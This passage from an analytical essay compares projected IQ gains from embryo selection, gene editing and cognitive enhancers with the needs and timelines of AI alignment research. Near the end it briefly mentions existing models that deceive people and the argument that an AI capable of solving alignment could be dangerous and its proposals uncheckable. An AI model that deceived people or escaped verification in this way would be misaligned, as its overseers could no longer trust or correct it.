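| Herasight's score, corrected for reliability | 0.20 | – | 7.3 |
| Nucleus | 0.19 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

The computational biologist Lior Pachter objected that Nucleus had assumed couples pair up at random. InfoVaticana quotes him as arguing that this assumption is false for cognitive traits and contradicts the scientific paper on which the calculation relies. When people choose partners with similar scores, their embryos differ less from each other relative to the population. If *m* is the correlation between partners' scores, √½ in the formula becomes √(½(1 − *m*)). Pachter's objection is correct, but with an *m* of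 0.2 it lowers the gain by only 11%, from 7.2 points to 6.4.

On September 11 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It concluded that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the ruling also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

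A score can raise the average and still usually fail to pick the best embryo, as happened with height in the large families. Suppose parents use a score with an *r*² of 0.20 to choose one of ten embryos, and siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5. The selected child would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling about 69% of the time, compared with 50% without selection. The 95% prediction interval around the child's expected IQ would be about ±26 points, compared with ±29 without a score.

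In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that polygenic screening of embryos lacked enough evidence of effectiveness and safety for clinical use, and that selecting for traits such as intelligence was outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that the practice is moving too fast for the evidence. According to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before anyone uses it on embryos. Sadeghi has responded to the charge that the company is selling eugenics by saying that it only gives people information.

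### From embryos to children

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many transfers fail. *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* (Bonhomme, 2026) cites American figures for 2022 showing that assisted reproduction led to a birth 37.5% of the time across all ages, and about 10% of the time or less for people over 40.

Suppose each transferred embryo has a 37.5% chance of leading to a birth, and the couple tries their ten embryos in order of score until one succeeds. The first child will often come from the second or third embryo, and sometimes from a much lower one. This reduces the expected gain by 40%, from 6.5 points to 3.9, because the couple is in effect choosing among only the three or four embryos that could have become a child. At a success rate of 10%, the gain falls to 1.1 points, and about a third of couples use all ten embryos without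 having a child. Clinics can improve the odds for each transfer by first discarding embryos with abnormal chromosomes, but that leaves fewer to choose from.

Parents are also unlikely to select on IQ alone. Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, and for height, body mass index, and hair and eye colour, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). If parents give equal weight to IQ and one unrelated trait, the gain in IQ falls to 1/√2, or 71%, of the gain from selecting on IQ alone. With IQ and three unrelated traits, it falls to half. The loss would be smaller for traits that tend to go with intelligence. Among British siblings, those with higher scores on Herasight's cognitive predictor seemed to have less heart and metabolic disease, though only the result for high blood pressure was clearly significant.

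Most of the people in the databases behind these scores have European ancestry. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* explains that a score's accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the genetic distance between the people in the database and the person being scored. In the American sample, the company's cognitive score had 89% of its usual effect in Hispanic children, 66% in African American children and 59% in East Asian American children. The last figure comes from only 136 children and could easily be off by 20 percentage points or more. The expected gain from selection falls in proportion to the score's effect.

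The next table applies these reductions one after another, starting with an *r*² of 0.16.

| | Ten embryos | Five embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Best embryo, selected on IQ alone | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| After allowing for failed transfers | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| With equal weight on one unrelated trait | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| If the score is also only 66% as effective | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Selecting only for IQ from a typical five embryos, using good polygenic scores, would probably yield a gain of about 2 points. A couple who collected embryos over several cycles while young could perhaps gain 4 or 5 points. Even the 12 points that GeneSmith projects for 500 embryos would count as weak amplification on Benson-Tilsen's scale.

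### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Iterated selection would avoid the limit on what one couple's embryos can offer. A laboratory would turn cells from high-scoring embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, select the best of those and repeat, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten, at an *r*² of 0.16, would add about 33 points if every round worked as well as the first. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up some of the genetic variation and a score built from today's population may predict poorly for such unusual genomes. Shulman and Bostrom, who assume a much more accurate score, put the upper limit for five rounds at 65 points. Nobody has a working version for humans. In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as TsviBT, 2025) includes a related method among those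 that seem feasible within two decades. He thinks the main obstacle is giving the cell the right epigenetic state, rather than the polygenic scores or producing a cell with the desired genome. To develop into a healthy baby, the cell needs the right chemical marks controlling which genes are active.

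## Projected gains from gene editing

Embryo selection can only choose among the combinations of variants that chance produces, while gene editing would change the variants themselves. GeneSmith projects a gain of 12 IQ points from choosing the best of 500 embryos and about 50 from making 500 edits to a single embryo. A later version of the model gives about 85 for editing. Either editing gain would be strong amplification on Benson-Tilsen's scale, but nobody can yet make close to 500 edits to an embryo.

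### Why editing scales differently

The gains from selection flatten as the number of embryos grows, but each extra edit adds its own expected effect, whatever the other edits did:

expected gain = *p*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>*b*<sub>n</sub>

Here *b* is the number of IQ points an edit would add if the variant really affects IQ, and *p* is the probability that it does. The probability matters because people inherit DNA in long stretches. Suppose four neighbouring variants nearly always occur together, and people who have them score 0.4 points higher. A study can detect this difference but can't identify which of the four variants causes it. If each is equally likely to be the cause, editing one adds an expected 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 points. GeneSmith's original projection also averages 0.1 points per edit.

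A clinic would make the most valuable edits first, so later ones would add less, but the decline would be slow because thousands of variants have small effects on IQ. At 0.1 points each, 150 edits would add 15 points. To gain that much by embryo selection, a couple would need about 3,000 embryos and a good modern polygenic score to choose among them. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that put the number of embryos in the tens of thousands.

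Some edits might add more than 0.1 IQ points. *embryo editing*, from the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, uses early genetic studies in which the largest effects were about half an IQ point. It calculates that one such edit would add as much as a round of embryo selection. Few variants have effects that large. Visscher and colleagues put the usual effect of a variant on a complex trait below 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points.

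Their own model covers diseases and blood measurements, not IQ. They calculate that changing the ten most useful variants would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. Five edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about 5 standard deviations. A few edits can have such large effects because some protective variants are both powerful and rare, so almost everyone could benefit from them. The variants linked to intelligence are much weaker. Even ten edits worth half a point each would add only 5 IQ points, a third of a standard deviation.

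### From 50 points to 85

GeneSmith's co-founder built the model on genetic data from a large study of intelligence and assumed that 20,000 variants affect IQ. After readers questioned the calculation, GeneSmith announced three changes.

The first corrected how the model adjusted for an unreliable test. The short reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health database, has a reliability of only about 0.6, compared with 0.9 for a good IQ test. Unreliability makes each variant's effect look smaller than it is. The right adjustment multiplies the effects by √(0.9/0.6) = 1.22, but the model had multiplied them by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

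The second change allowed for indirect effects, in which a variant helps children through their parents' behaviour. The revised model counts 82% of each effect as direct, down from 100% in the original.

Both changes lower the projection. The third raises it, by assuming a better predictor of IQ.

| Version of the model | Gain from 500 edits |
|---|---|
| Original | 50 |
| After correcting the reliability mistake | 41 |
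| After also counting only direct effects | 34 |
| After also assuming a better predictor | 85 |

GeneSmith gave only the first and last figures. The middle two follow from the sizes of the corrections, which implies that the better predictor multiplies the gain by about 2.5. GeneSmith adopted this assumption after talking to an embryo-selection company, whose predictor is not public, so outsiders cannot check the reason for raising the projection from 34 to 85. They can check the reasons for lowering it from 50 to 34.

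### Are the estimated effects real?

As with small trials, the largest of many noisy estimates are large partly by luck. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the estimates towards zero. If true effects are typically 0.1 points in size and each estimate has an error of about the same size, the best guess for a variant with an estimated effect of 0.4 points is 0.2.

Critics argue that GeneSmith's model shrinks its effect estimates too little because it compares variants within each stretch of DNA but doesn't correct for picking the most extreme results from more than a thousand stretches. The co-founder replied that the model counts a variant as real only when the evidence outweighs how improbable it was to begin with. The assumption of 20,000 variants also limits how large their effects are likely to be anywhere in the genome, so the model already shrinks the estimates a good deal.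 It could still shrink them too little if that assumption is wrong. Visscher and colleagues point out that if the estimates are 10% too high, the projected gain will also be 10% too high.

Some variants are also associated with higher IQ without causing it, such as those that are more common in families that can afford good schools. Editing them into another child's DNA would not raise that child's IQ. The probability *p* doesn't correct for this, because the method only works out which neighbouring variant best accounts for the association. One critic guesses that two-thirds of the effects are not causal.

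GeneSmith replies that siblings provide a natural experiment, since chance decides which of their parents' variants each one inherits. This is a good argument for using family data, as the study behind the 82% figure did. But researchers use the family data only to scale down the effects as a group. They still choose the individual variants mainly by comparing unrelated people, and these could be worse than average.

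Indirect effects raise a similar problem. If a variant makes parents more attentive, their children may benefit whether or not they inherit it. Editing it into an embryo would not help that child, though it might help the child's own children. One critic thought the direct share could be 66% instead of 82%, which would reduce the 85 points to 68. GeneSmith's co-founder answered that the lower figure belonged to a score for education, not intelligence. The sibling studies in the last section are consistent with either view. Herasight's results imply a direct share of about 88%, and those of Lin, Procopio and colleagues imply between 50% and 71%. With a direct share between 50% and 88%, the gain from 500 edits would be between 52 and 91 points.

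These discounts probably overlap. The critic's guess that two-thirds of effects are not causal presumably includes indirect effects, which the revised model has already removed. Taking a third of 85 points gives 28, but this discounts indirect effects twice. Undoing the 18% reduction for indirect effects first gives 103 points, a third of which is 34. Even this figure may discount twice for some of the uncertainty about neighbouring variants.

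| Reason the gain could be wrong | Does the revised model allow for it? |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about which neighbouring variant matters | Yes, through *p* |
| Lucky estimates | Yes, though perhaps not enough |
| Partners with similar IQs | Yes, assuming a correlation of 0.4 |
| Indirect effects | Yes, a reduction of 18% |
| An unreliable test | Yes, which raises the gain |
| Interactions between variants, or overshooting an optimum | No |
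| Failed edits and accidental changes | No |

When people with similar IQs have children together, genetic variants that raise IQ collect in the same families. The measured effect of each variant then includes part of the effects of the others.

### An IQ of 185

Adding 85 points to an average embryo gives an IQ of 185. If IQ follows a bell curve that far out, about 60 of the world's 8 billion people are above 185. No test can identify them reliably, and GeneSmith thinks tests could be made to work up to 150 or 170 at most. Nearly all the data behind the model come from people with IQs between 70 and 130.

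The edited genome would be even more unusual than the IQ. In the original model, common variants explain 19% of the variance in scores on the Biobank test, or about 28% after correcting for the test's reliability. If people differed only in these variants, their IQs would have a standard deviation of √0.28 × 15 = 7.9 points. Among 8 billion people, the person with the most favorable variants should be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, or 50 points. The original projection therefore roughly matches the best set of common variants that anyone alive is likely to have, and the revised projection far exceeds it.

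The model adds the effects of edits together. This assumption is hard to test, because other rules give almost the same answer for the few variants by which most people differ. Suppose one rule adds 0.17 points per edit and another multiplies IQ by 1.0017 per edit. After ten edits, both take an IQ of 100 to 101.7. After 500, the first gives 185 and the second 234. The real effect of each edit could also shrink as edits accumulate, in which case both figures would be too high.

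Visscher and colleagues report that studies of people and breeding experiments in animals have found that most genetic variation is additive. However, they warn that harmful combinations of rare variants could go unnoticed because so few people have them. They also modelled traits for which natural selection favours a middle value. A large change in such a trait could substantially reduce an edited person's health or fertility.

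Some critics expect edits to overshoot because many of the 20,000 variants may act on the same few properties of the brain, such as the level of a chemical that neurons use to signal. If most people have slightly too little of it, every variant that raises the level will look helpful, but combining them all could produce far too much. Suppose the average person is 10 units below the best level, each edit adds one unit, and the harm grows with the square of the distance from the best level. The first edit reduces the harm from 100 to 81, a gain of 19, and the tenth reduces it to zero. After 20 edits, the person is 10 units too high and the harm is 100 again. Multiplying the first edit's gain by 20 would give a predicted gain of 380, but the actual gain is zero.

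GeneSmith answers with examples of extreme change that worked. Farmers have bred chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining genetic variants that already existed. Shawn Bradley, a former basketball player, is more than 7 standard deviations taller than average, and his DNA contains an exceptional number of variants that increase height.

The chickens show that additive effects can go very far in at least one trait. But breeders had many generations to discard failed combinations, and they accepted birds in poor health. A human generation takes decades, and nobody could discard the failures. Bradley is a single case, chosen because he was healthy and very tall, and GeneSmith agrees that his case isn't enough evidence. Body size may also be easier to increase than intelligence, which selection has pushed harder towards an optimum. However, ancient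 DNA suggests that selection still favoured variants linked to intelligence within the last 9,000 years, so intelligence had probably not reached that optimum.

GeneSmith would not make the first edited children much more extreme than people who already exist. That limits the gain more for embryos with a higher expected IQ. If the ceiling were an IQ of 160, an embryo with an expected IQ of 100 could gain 60 points, but one with an expected IQ of 120 could gain only 40. Within that limit, an additive model is a reasonable guess, but very little evidence supports the full 85-point gain.

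### How many edits are possible?

In the simplest method, a technician injects editing molecules into a newly fertilized egg. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison for using this method to produce the first gene-edited babies, whose birth he announced in 2018. The edits must be made before the first cell division, or different cells will end up with different DNA. Too many editing molecules kill the cell. In 2025 GeneSmith estimated that this method allows perhaps five edits. Five edits would add less than 1 IQ point at 0.17 points each, or 2.5 points at half a point each. Choosing among five embryos would probably gain about as much, without altering any DNA.

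More edits also mean a higher risk of mistakes. If each edit has a 1% chance of causing an accidental change elsewhere in the genome, an embryo with five edits has a 95% chance of having no such changes, while an embryo with 500 edits has less than a 1% chance.

Editing stem cells first would avoid both problems. A laboratory could make a few edits, grow many copies of the cells, read their DNA, keep a cell without mistakes and repeat. The best published results GeneSmith found for a single round were 31 edits with base editors, which change single DNA letters, and three with the more versatile prime editors. Both came from an unusually easy type of cell to edit. GeneSmith put the record for stem cells at about ten edits in total as of early 2025. A student at Harvard had made several thousand edits in one cell, but only by targeting a sequence that occurs thousands of times, which is much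 easier than changing 500 different ones.

The laboratory would then have to turn the edited cell into a baby. Stem cells from an embryo normally lose the ability to form a whole body once they grow in a dish. In 2023, Sergiy Velychko and colleagues found that a modified reprogramming protein, super-SOX, can restore this ability in mice. In the best cell line, 90% of the embryos led to live births. But some of the cells lost epigenetic marks, and the method still needs a donor embryo to form the placenta. In 2025, Velychko was seeking $4 million to test it in marmoset monkeys.

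The companies Conception and Ovelle are trying to make eggs from stem cells. If only the egg carried the edits, the child would get one edited copy of each variant and roughly half the gain. GeneSmith's own company is trying to make dozens or hundreds of edits in stem cells. Other firms have more modest aims. Origin Genomics in New York, for example, is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

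Visscher and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years, but that it was highly uncertain whether this would ever be practical. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven*, a comment in the same issue, judged the risk considerable and the benefits uncertain even for preventing disease.

The law is another obstacle. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to edit embryos that would become children. GeneSmith doubts that the agency has authority over such editing, but no court has decided the question. By GeneSmith's count, more than a dozen countries have no law against it. Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates prohibit it with exceptions, mostly for health, that may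 not cover editing for intelligence.

### Editing the brains of living adults

In 2023 GeneSmith proposed editing the brains of adults, including alignment researchers. Doctors would pack editing molecules into tiny fat particles or harmless viruses, inject them into the blood, and repeat the treatment until most brain cells had received hundreds of edits. The main difficulty is delivery. The liver traps many of the particles, the barrier between blood and brain keeps others out, and the immune system may attack repeat doses. Researchers have made one edit in about 60% of the neurons in a mouse's brain, but hundreds of edits in a human brain would be far harder. Velychko considered delivery to adult brains hopeless. Many of the relevant genes also have most of their effect before birth or in childhood. One gene active in young neurons is about 80 times less active by age 27 than at its peak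 before birth. In GeneSmith's model, the gain was 79% smaller than from perfect edits to an embryo, so edits worth 30 points in an embryo would add about 6 in an adult.

Editing adults was attractive because it could help sooner. An embryo edited in 2030 would not be a 25-year-old researcher until 2055, while a trained adult who gained even 6 points could use them at once. In 2023 GeneSmith estimated a 10% chance of having a treatment ready for human trials within five years. GeneSmith's company has since hired an expert in making many edits at once and begun laboratory experiments on cells, which would be a first step towards editing either adults or embryos.

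## The gains compared with what the strategies need

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how many IQ points their plan requires. They argue that today's best scientists can't judge their own theories of alignment well enough. They ask for an improvement of one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann, but this amount is a guess, and they don't define a step.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), a list of ways in which human intelligence amplification (HIA) might make AI more dangerous, Benson-Tilsen describes a strong gain as 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius, or a genius into a world-class one. By his other definition, strong amplification starts at 2.5 standard deviations, or 37.5 points, so a gain of 30 would be only medium. He did not calculate either figure from what alignment requires.

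His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) aims much higher, at many people 7 standard deviations above average (an IQ of 205). On a bell curve, about 1 person in 800 billion is that intelligent, so there is roughly a 1% chance that even one such person is alive today. Benson-Tilsen argues that surviving advanced AI will probably involve philosophical problems that nobody now alive could solve in the few decades available. That is a reason to want people more intelligent than anyone living, but it doesn't favour 7 standard deviations over 6.5 or 8. He stops at 7 because he thinks larger changes would add unnecessary risk. The post's summary table compares methods using what he repeatedly calls "made-up numbers".

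Even the method he expects to work would leave most people below 205. He estimates that choosing or building a child's genome could add about 50 IQ points. If these children averaged 150 instead of 100, with the same spread of IQs as the general population, about 1 in 8,000 would reach 205. Producing 100 such people would take about 800,000 children.

### All the gains in one table

The figures for methylphenidate, modafinil and brain stimulation follow the three readings from earlier sections: low if only one task improves, middle if the simple rule applies, and high if the whole effect acts through general intelligence. For the other rows, the figures range from cautious to optimistic estimates.

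| Intervention | Low | Middle | High | How long the gain lasts | Who can use it | When it could help research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatine | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | Unknown after stopping | Adults | Now |
| Methylphenidate | 0.4 | 3.2 | 6.3 | Hours | Adults with a prescription | Now |
| Modafinil | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | Hours | Adults with a prescription | Now |
| Direct current during memory training | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 | Uncertain | Adults | Now |
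| N-back training | 0 | 0.9 | 2.3 | Uncertain | Adults | Now |
| Full sleep, if short of it one day in four | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | While the habit lasts | People who sleep badly | Now |
| An extra year of school | 1 | 2 | 5 | Possibly decades | Mostly children and teenagers | Mid-2030s |
| Embryo selection | 1 | 2 | 7 | Life | Children conceived by IVF | Late 2040s |
| Five edits to an embryo | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 | Life | Future children, where legal | Late 2040s at the earliest |
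| 500 edits to an embryo | 28 | 50 | 85 | Life | Future children | 2050s or later, if ever |
| Five rounds of iterated selection | – | 33 | 65 | Life | Future children | 2050s or later, if ever |
| Editing adult brains | 0 | 6 | 45 | Probably life | Adults | Unknown |

Every method available today gives only weak amplification, even in the high column. Only methods that nobody can yet carry out reach 30 points. The high figures for drugs are hard to believe. The pattern of methylphenidate's effects across tests suggests a gain of at most one or two points, about a fifteenth of the smaller gain that Benson-Tilsen calls strong.

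In the last row, the 6-point estimate comes from GeneSmith's model, and the 45-point estimate is the top of Benson-Tilsen's "optimistic ceiling" of 2 to 3 standard deviations.

### Do small gains add up?

A researcher could take creatine and methylphenidate, do n-back training with a current running through the scalp, and sleep properly. The gains from these add up to 0.7 points using the low figures, 7.6 using the middle figures, and 16 using the high figures. The high total would barely count as medium amplification. None of the trials behind the table tested the whole combination.

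Treatments that work in the same way probably give less together than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose drowsiness lowers a researcher's score by 4 points, and caffeine and modafinil each remove half of whatever drowsiness remains. Either drug alone adds 2 points, but together they add 3. A third such drug would add half a point, and no number of them would add more than 4 in total. Benson-Tilsen expects most weak methods to level off like this. He also notes that beyond some dose, more stimulants make thinking worse.

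Errors in the estimates can accumulate even when the benefits are not additive. If publication bias inflates each of five results by 1 point, their total is 5 points too high.

Benson-Tilsen also discusses what he calls Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain raised intelligence without a drawback, evolution would probably have made it already. An easy improvement is therefore likely to have a drawback or to depend on something our ancestors lacked, such as plentiful food to fuel a brain that burns more energy. The knapsack trial fits the law, because stimulants made people persist for longer but work less systematically. The law doesn't rule out gains for researchers, though, because evolution favoured having surviving children rather than doing good mathematics.

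The best argument for stacking is that general intelligence may depend on many separate parts of the brain, as Thomson believed. A treatment for each part might then add a little without interfering with the others. Benson-Tilsen accepts that some mixture of supplements, stimulation and training could conceivably reach medium or even strong amplification this way. Models of gene editing make a similar assumption about hundreds of genetic variants. Geneticists can estimate each variant's effect from data on very large numbers of people, but nobody has comparable data for combinations of drugs and training.

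Testing even one pair of treatments would require a large trial with four groups: one given the first treatment, one the second, one both and one neither. Detecting a single effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 800 people. Detecting that the combined effect is 0.2 standard deviations smaller than the sum of the separate effects takes about 3,100, because the comparison includes the random errors of all four groups.

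Until someone runs such trials, 2 or 3 points seems a generous estimate of the total gain an adult could get from combining the methods now available, and the gain would last only while the drugs were active.

### Counting people above 160

Small gains look more impressive when Benson-Tilsen counts how many people they lift above an IQ of 160. He imagines that a random 10% of the population gains half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points. Users who started at 152.5 or higher would then reach 160. About 1 person in 4,300 has an IQ of at least 152.5, compared with 1 in 31,600 for 160, so people above 160 become 7.3 times as common among the users. In the whole population, the number rises by a factor of

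0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1.6

He compares this with a method that adds 3 standard deviations, or 45 points, but reaches only 1% of people. Users can then reach 160 from a starting score of 115, and about 1 person in 6 scores 115 or higher. People above 160 become 5,000 times as common among users, so their number in the whole population rises about 50-fold.

If everyone gains 2 points, the same method gives a 1.7-fold rise in the number of people above 160, since about 1 person in 18,000 has an IQ of at least 158. By this measure, giving 2 points to everyone does slightly better than giving 7.5 points to a tenth of the population. But each person has gained only 2 points, and those newly above 160 already had IQs of 158 or 159.

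Other measures rank the three cases differently. The last two rows of this table use the output model, in which β is the rise in log output per 15 IQ points, and assume for simplicity that everyone does research.

| | 2 points for everyone | 7.5 points for 10% | 45 points for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People above 160 | × 1.7 | × 1.6 | × 51 |
| People above 175 | × 2.0 | × 2.1 | × 795 |
| Expected number above 205 worldwide | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2,500 |
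| Average output, β = 0.3 | +4.1% | +1.6% | +1.5% |
| Average output, β = 0.7 | +9.8% | +4.2% | +7.2% |

A tiny gain for everyone raises average output more than a huge gain for a few, but it adds almost no one to the number of people above 205, which is what Benson-Tilsen wants to increase. The case for strong methods therefore depends on alignment needing people above some very high threshold. If it needs a large amount of competent work instead, a small gain that reaches everyone would be better. All of these figures assume that the bell curve holds at extremes where nobody can test it.

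A count of very intelligent people also leaves out what they choose to do. On a bell curve with a world average of 100, about 250,000 people already have IQs above 160. The true number is probably lower, because test makers set 100 as the average for rich countries, not the world. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, estimates of the number of people above 145 ranged from 1 million to 11 million, and this correction made a large difference to them.

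One commenter there argued that almost none of these people work on the risks of AI, even though the subject is now well known, and inferred that intelligence does little to improve strategic judgement. Another explanation is that most people choose careers for other reasons and stay in them. Either way, recruitment may be cheaper than enhancement. If there are only 25,000 people with IQs above 160, persuading 1 in 100 of them to work on alignment would provide 250 researchers.

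### A team of 100

This example assumes that 100 of today's alignment researchers each gain 2 IQ points for as long as they work. It also assumes that one researcher-year in a thousand produces a decisive insight, so the team expects to wait 10 years for one. The table covers the range of slopes from the section on research output, including 0.15, the guess for the first few years after an adult's gain.

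| Slope (β) | Team's output | Equivalent to hiring | Average wait for an insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.3% | 1.3 people | 9.6 years |
| 0.15 | +2.0% | 2 people | 9.4 years |
| 0.3 | +4.1% | 4 people | 8.7 years |
| 0.7 | +9.8% | 10 people | 7.3 years |

A gain like this would be worth having if it were cheap and safe. At the central slope, it is like adding four people to the team without paying their salaries. But it shortens the wait for an insight by little more than a year, and only if the team could eventually have found one anyway. If the insight is beyond all 100 of them, adding 2 points probably won't change that. It also wouldn't necessarily make them better at noticing their own mistakes.

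The benefit could disappear if AI developers took the same pill. Suppose dangerous AI is 10 years away and everyone's research speeds up by 4%. The alignment team gets 4% more done each year, but the AI arrives after about 9.6 years. Since 1.04 × 9.6 is about 10, the team finishes the same amount of work before the deadline as it would have without the pill. This assumes that AI progress depends only on researchers' output. If computing power also limits it, AI progress would speed up by less than 4%, and the alignment team would get slightly more done before the deadline than it would have without the pill.

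One of the objections that Benson-Tilsen collects makes this worse for weak methods. The objection is that a modest gain for everyone could help developers of more powerful AI more than it helps alignment researchers. The developers can divide the work among many fairly intelligent people, try many ideas and see which ones succeed. Alignment ideas build on each other in sequence, and experiments on existing systems may reveal little about far more capable ones, so alignment would benefit mainly from extremely intelligent people. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and the ability to stay sensible without feedback, which an IQ gain might not improve. Benson-Tilsen doesn't endorse every objection he lists, but he does assume that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it to people with good intentions seems to him unethical and impractical.

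### Children conceived now would start in the late 2040s

A child conceived by IVF in early 2027 would turn 20 in 2047. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen (posting as TsviBT, 2026) estimates that an enhanced child would take 15 to 20 years to start contributing, citing von Neumann, who was making significant contributions to mathematics by about 20. A commenter had suggested 20 to 25 years. Few people do research at 15, so the late 2040s or early 2050s seems more realistic.

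That is for embryo selection, which adds only a few points. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that with $200 million to $1 billion, laboratories could develop strong genetic enhancement within 5 to 10 years. The first children would then begin research between about 2051 and 2062. Another commenter guessed that strong enhancement would take about 50 years to develop, because scientists would have to watch one cautiously modified generation grow up before attempting larger changes.

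Many forecasts for AI are much shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The forecast changed mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics, which included solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

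Paul Christiano, who funded the 2023 creatine trial, gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

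A child conceived now would be 2 in 2030 and 12 or 13 in 2040. Erdil's forecast leaves a 50% chance that full automation comes after his median date, so the child might still grow up in time. On Patel's forecast, the child almost certainly would not, unless governments or companies stopped AI development. Only the weak methods could help within a few years, because those that might be strong enough would take decades.

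Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement would be too slow if AI development continued. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they say this would be true even if less capable AI supplied the medical technology to make people much smarter than Einstein, because solving alignment would still take a large number of such people years or decades. They therefore put shutting down the AI companies first, and they welcome allies who want a shutdown but oppose enhancement.

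### AI as a rival source of research

An alignment team that wants 4% more output can use AI instead of enhancing its researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates the share of the company's research done by AI. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, led 26% of its AI research and development. According to Patel's essay on mathematics, that figure is from August, up from under 1% in February.

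The output model converts this into a rough IQ equivalent. If people do the remaining 74% of the work with the same effort as before, total output is 1/0.74 = 1.35 times what they could manage alone. At a slope of 0.3, that is equivalent to giving every researcher 15 IQ points. At 0.7 it is 6.5 points, and at 0.1 it is 45.

This calculation assumes that the AI's work adds to what people do, is as useful as theirs and takes no time to supervise. All three assumptions probably make the result too high, but even a tenth of that gain in output would be similar to what 2 IQ points would add.

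OpenAI tracks the share of research tasks that its agents complete without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures by how long the task would take a person:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are success rates, so we can't convert them into a gain in output without knowing how many such tasks there are and how long the failures take to fix. The rates also vary with the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only about 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

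Time saved is easier to convert. Suppose AI saves a scientist seven hours a week, so that a 45-hour week accomplishes what would otherwise take 52 hours. Output then rises by 16%, equivalent to about 7 IQ points at a slope of 0.3. That is more than twice the generous estimate for all the enhancements an adult can now combine. The real gain would be smaller if the scientist spent the saved hours producing ideas that nobody had time to check.

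Whether AI can do the kind of research that alignment needs is a separate question. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that it could also do alignment research. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on this, because they think an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous. They also see no reliable way to train an AI for the task or to check its proposals, because nobody knows what a correct answer looks like.

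Patel's argument for rapid progress partly supports their distinction. He expects AI to transform AI research because developers can test whether a new method makes a model better, much as mathematicians can check a proof. Alignment has many testable problems too, such as finding out when existing models deceive people, and AI already seems to offer more help with these than small cognitive gains would. It is much less clear that AI can judge whether an untested theory will hold for a superintelligence, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to do.

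AI could also make small human gains more valuable. According to OpenAI's September report, people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Suppose AI doubles the output of a team of 100. If 2 more IQ points improve the researchers' choices enough to raise that output by 4%, the gain equals the work of eight unassisted researchers, compared with four without AI. Human gains would lose this added value if AI also became better than people at making those choices.

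### Long timelines, a pause and adult methods

Benson-Tilsen's first reply to the timing objection is that confidence in short timelines is a mistake. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he urged people to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next 10. In March 2026 he still saw no good case for putting the chance of AGI within 15 years above 80%. Even at 80%, children conceived now would have a 1 in 5 chance of reaching 15 before AGI arrived.

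The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, according to Wiblin (2026). But Ord said this in early July, before the results in mathematics that changed Patel's mind.

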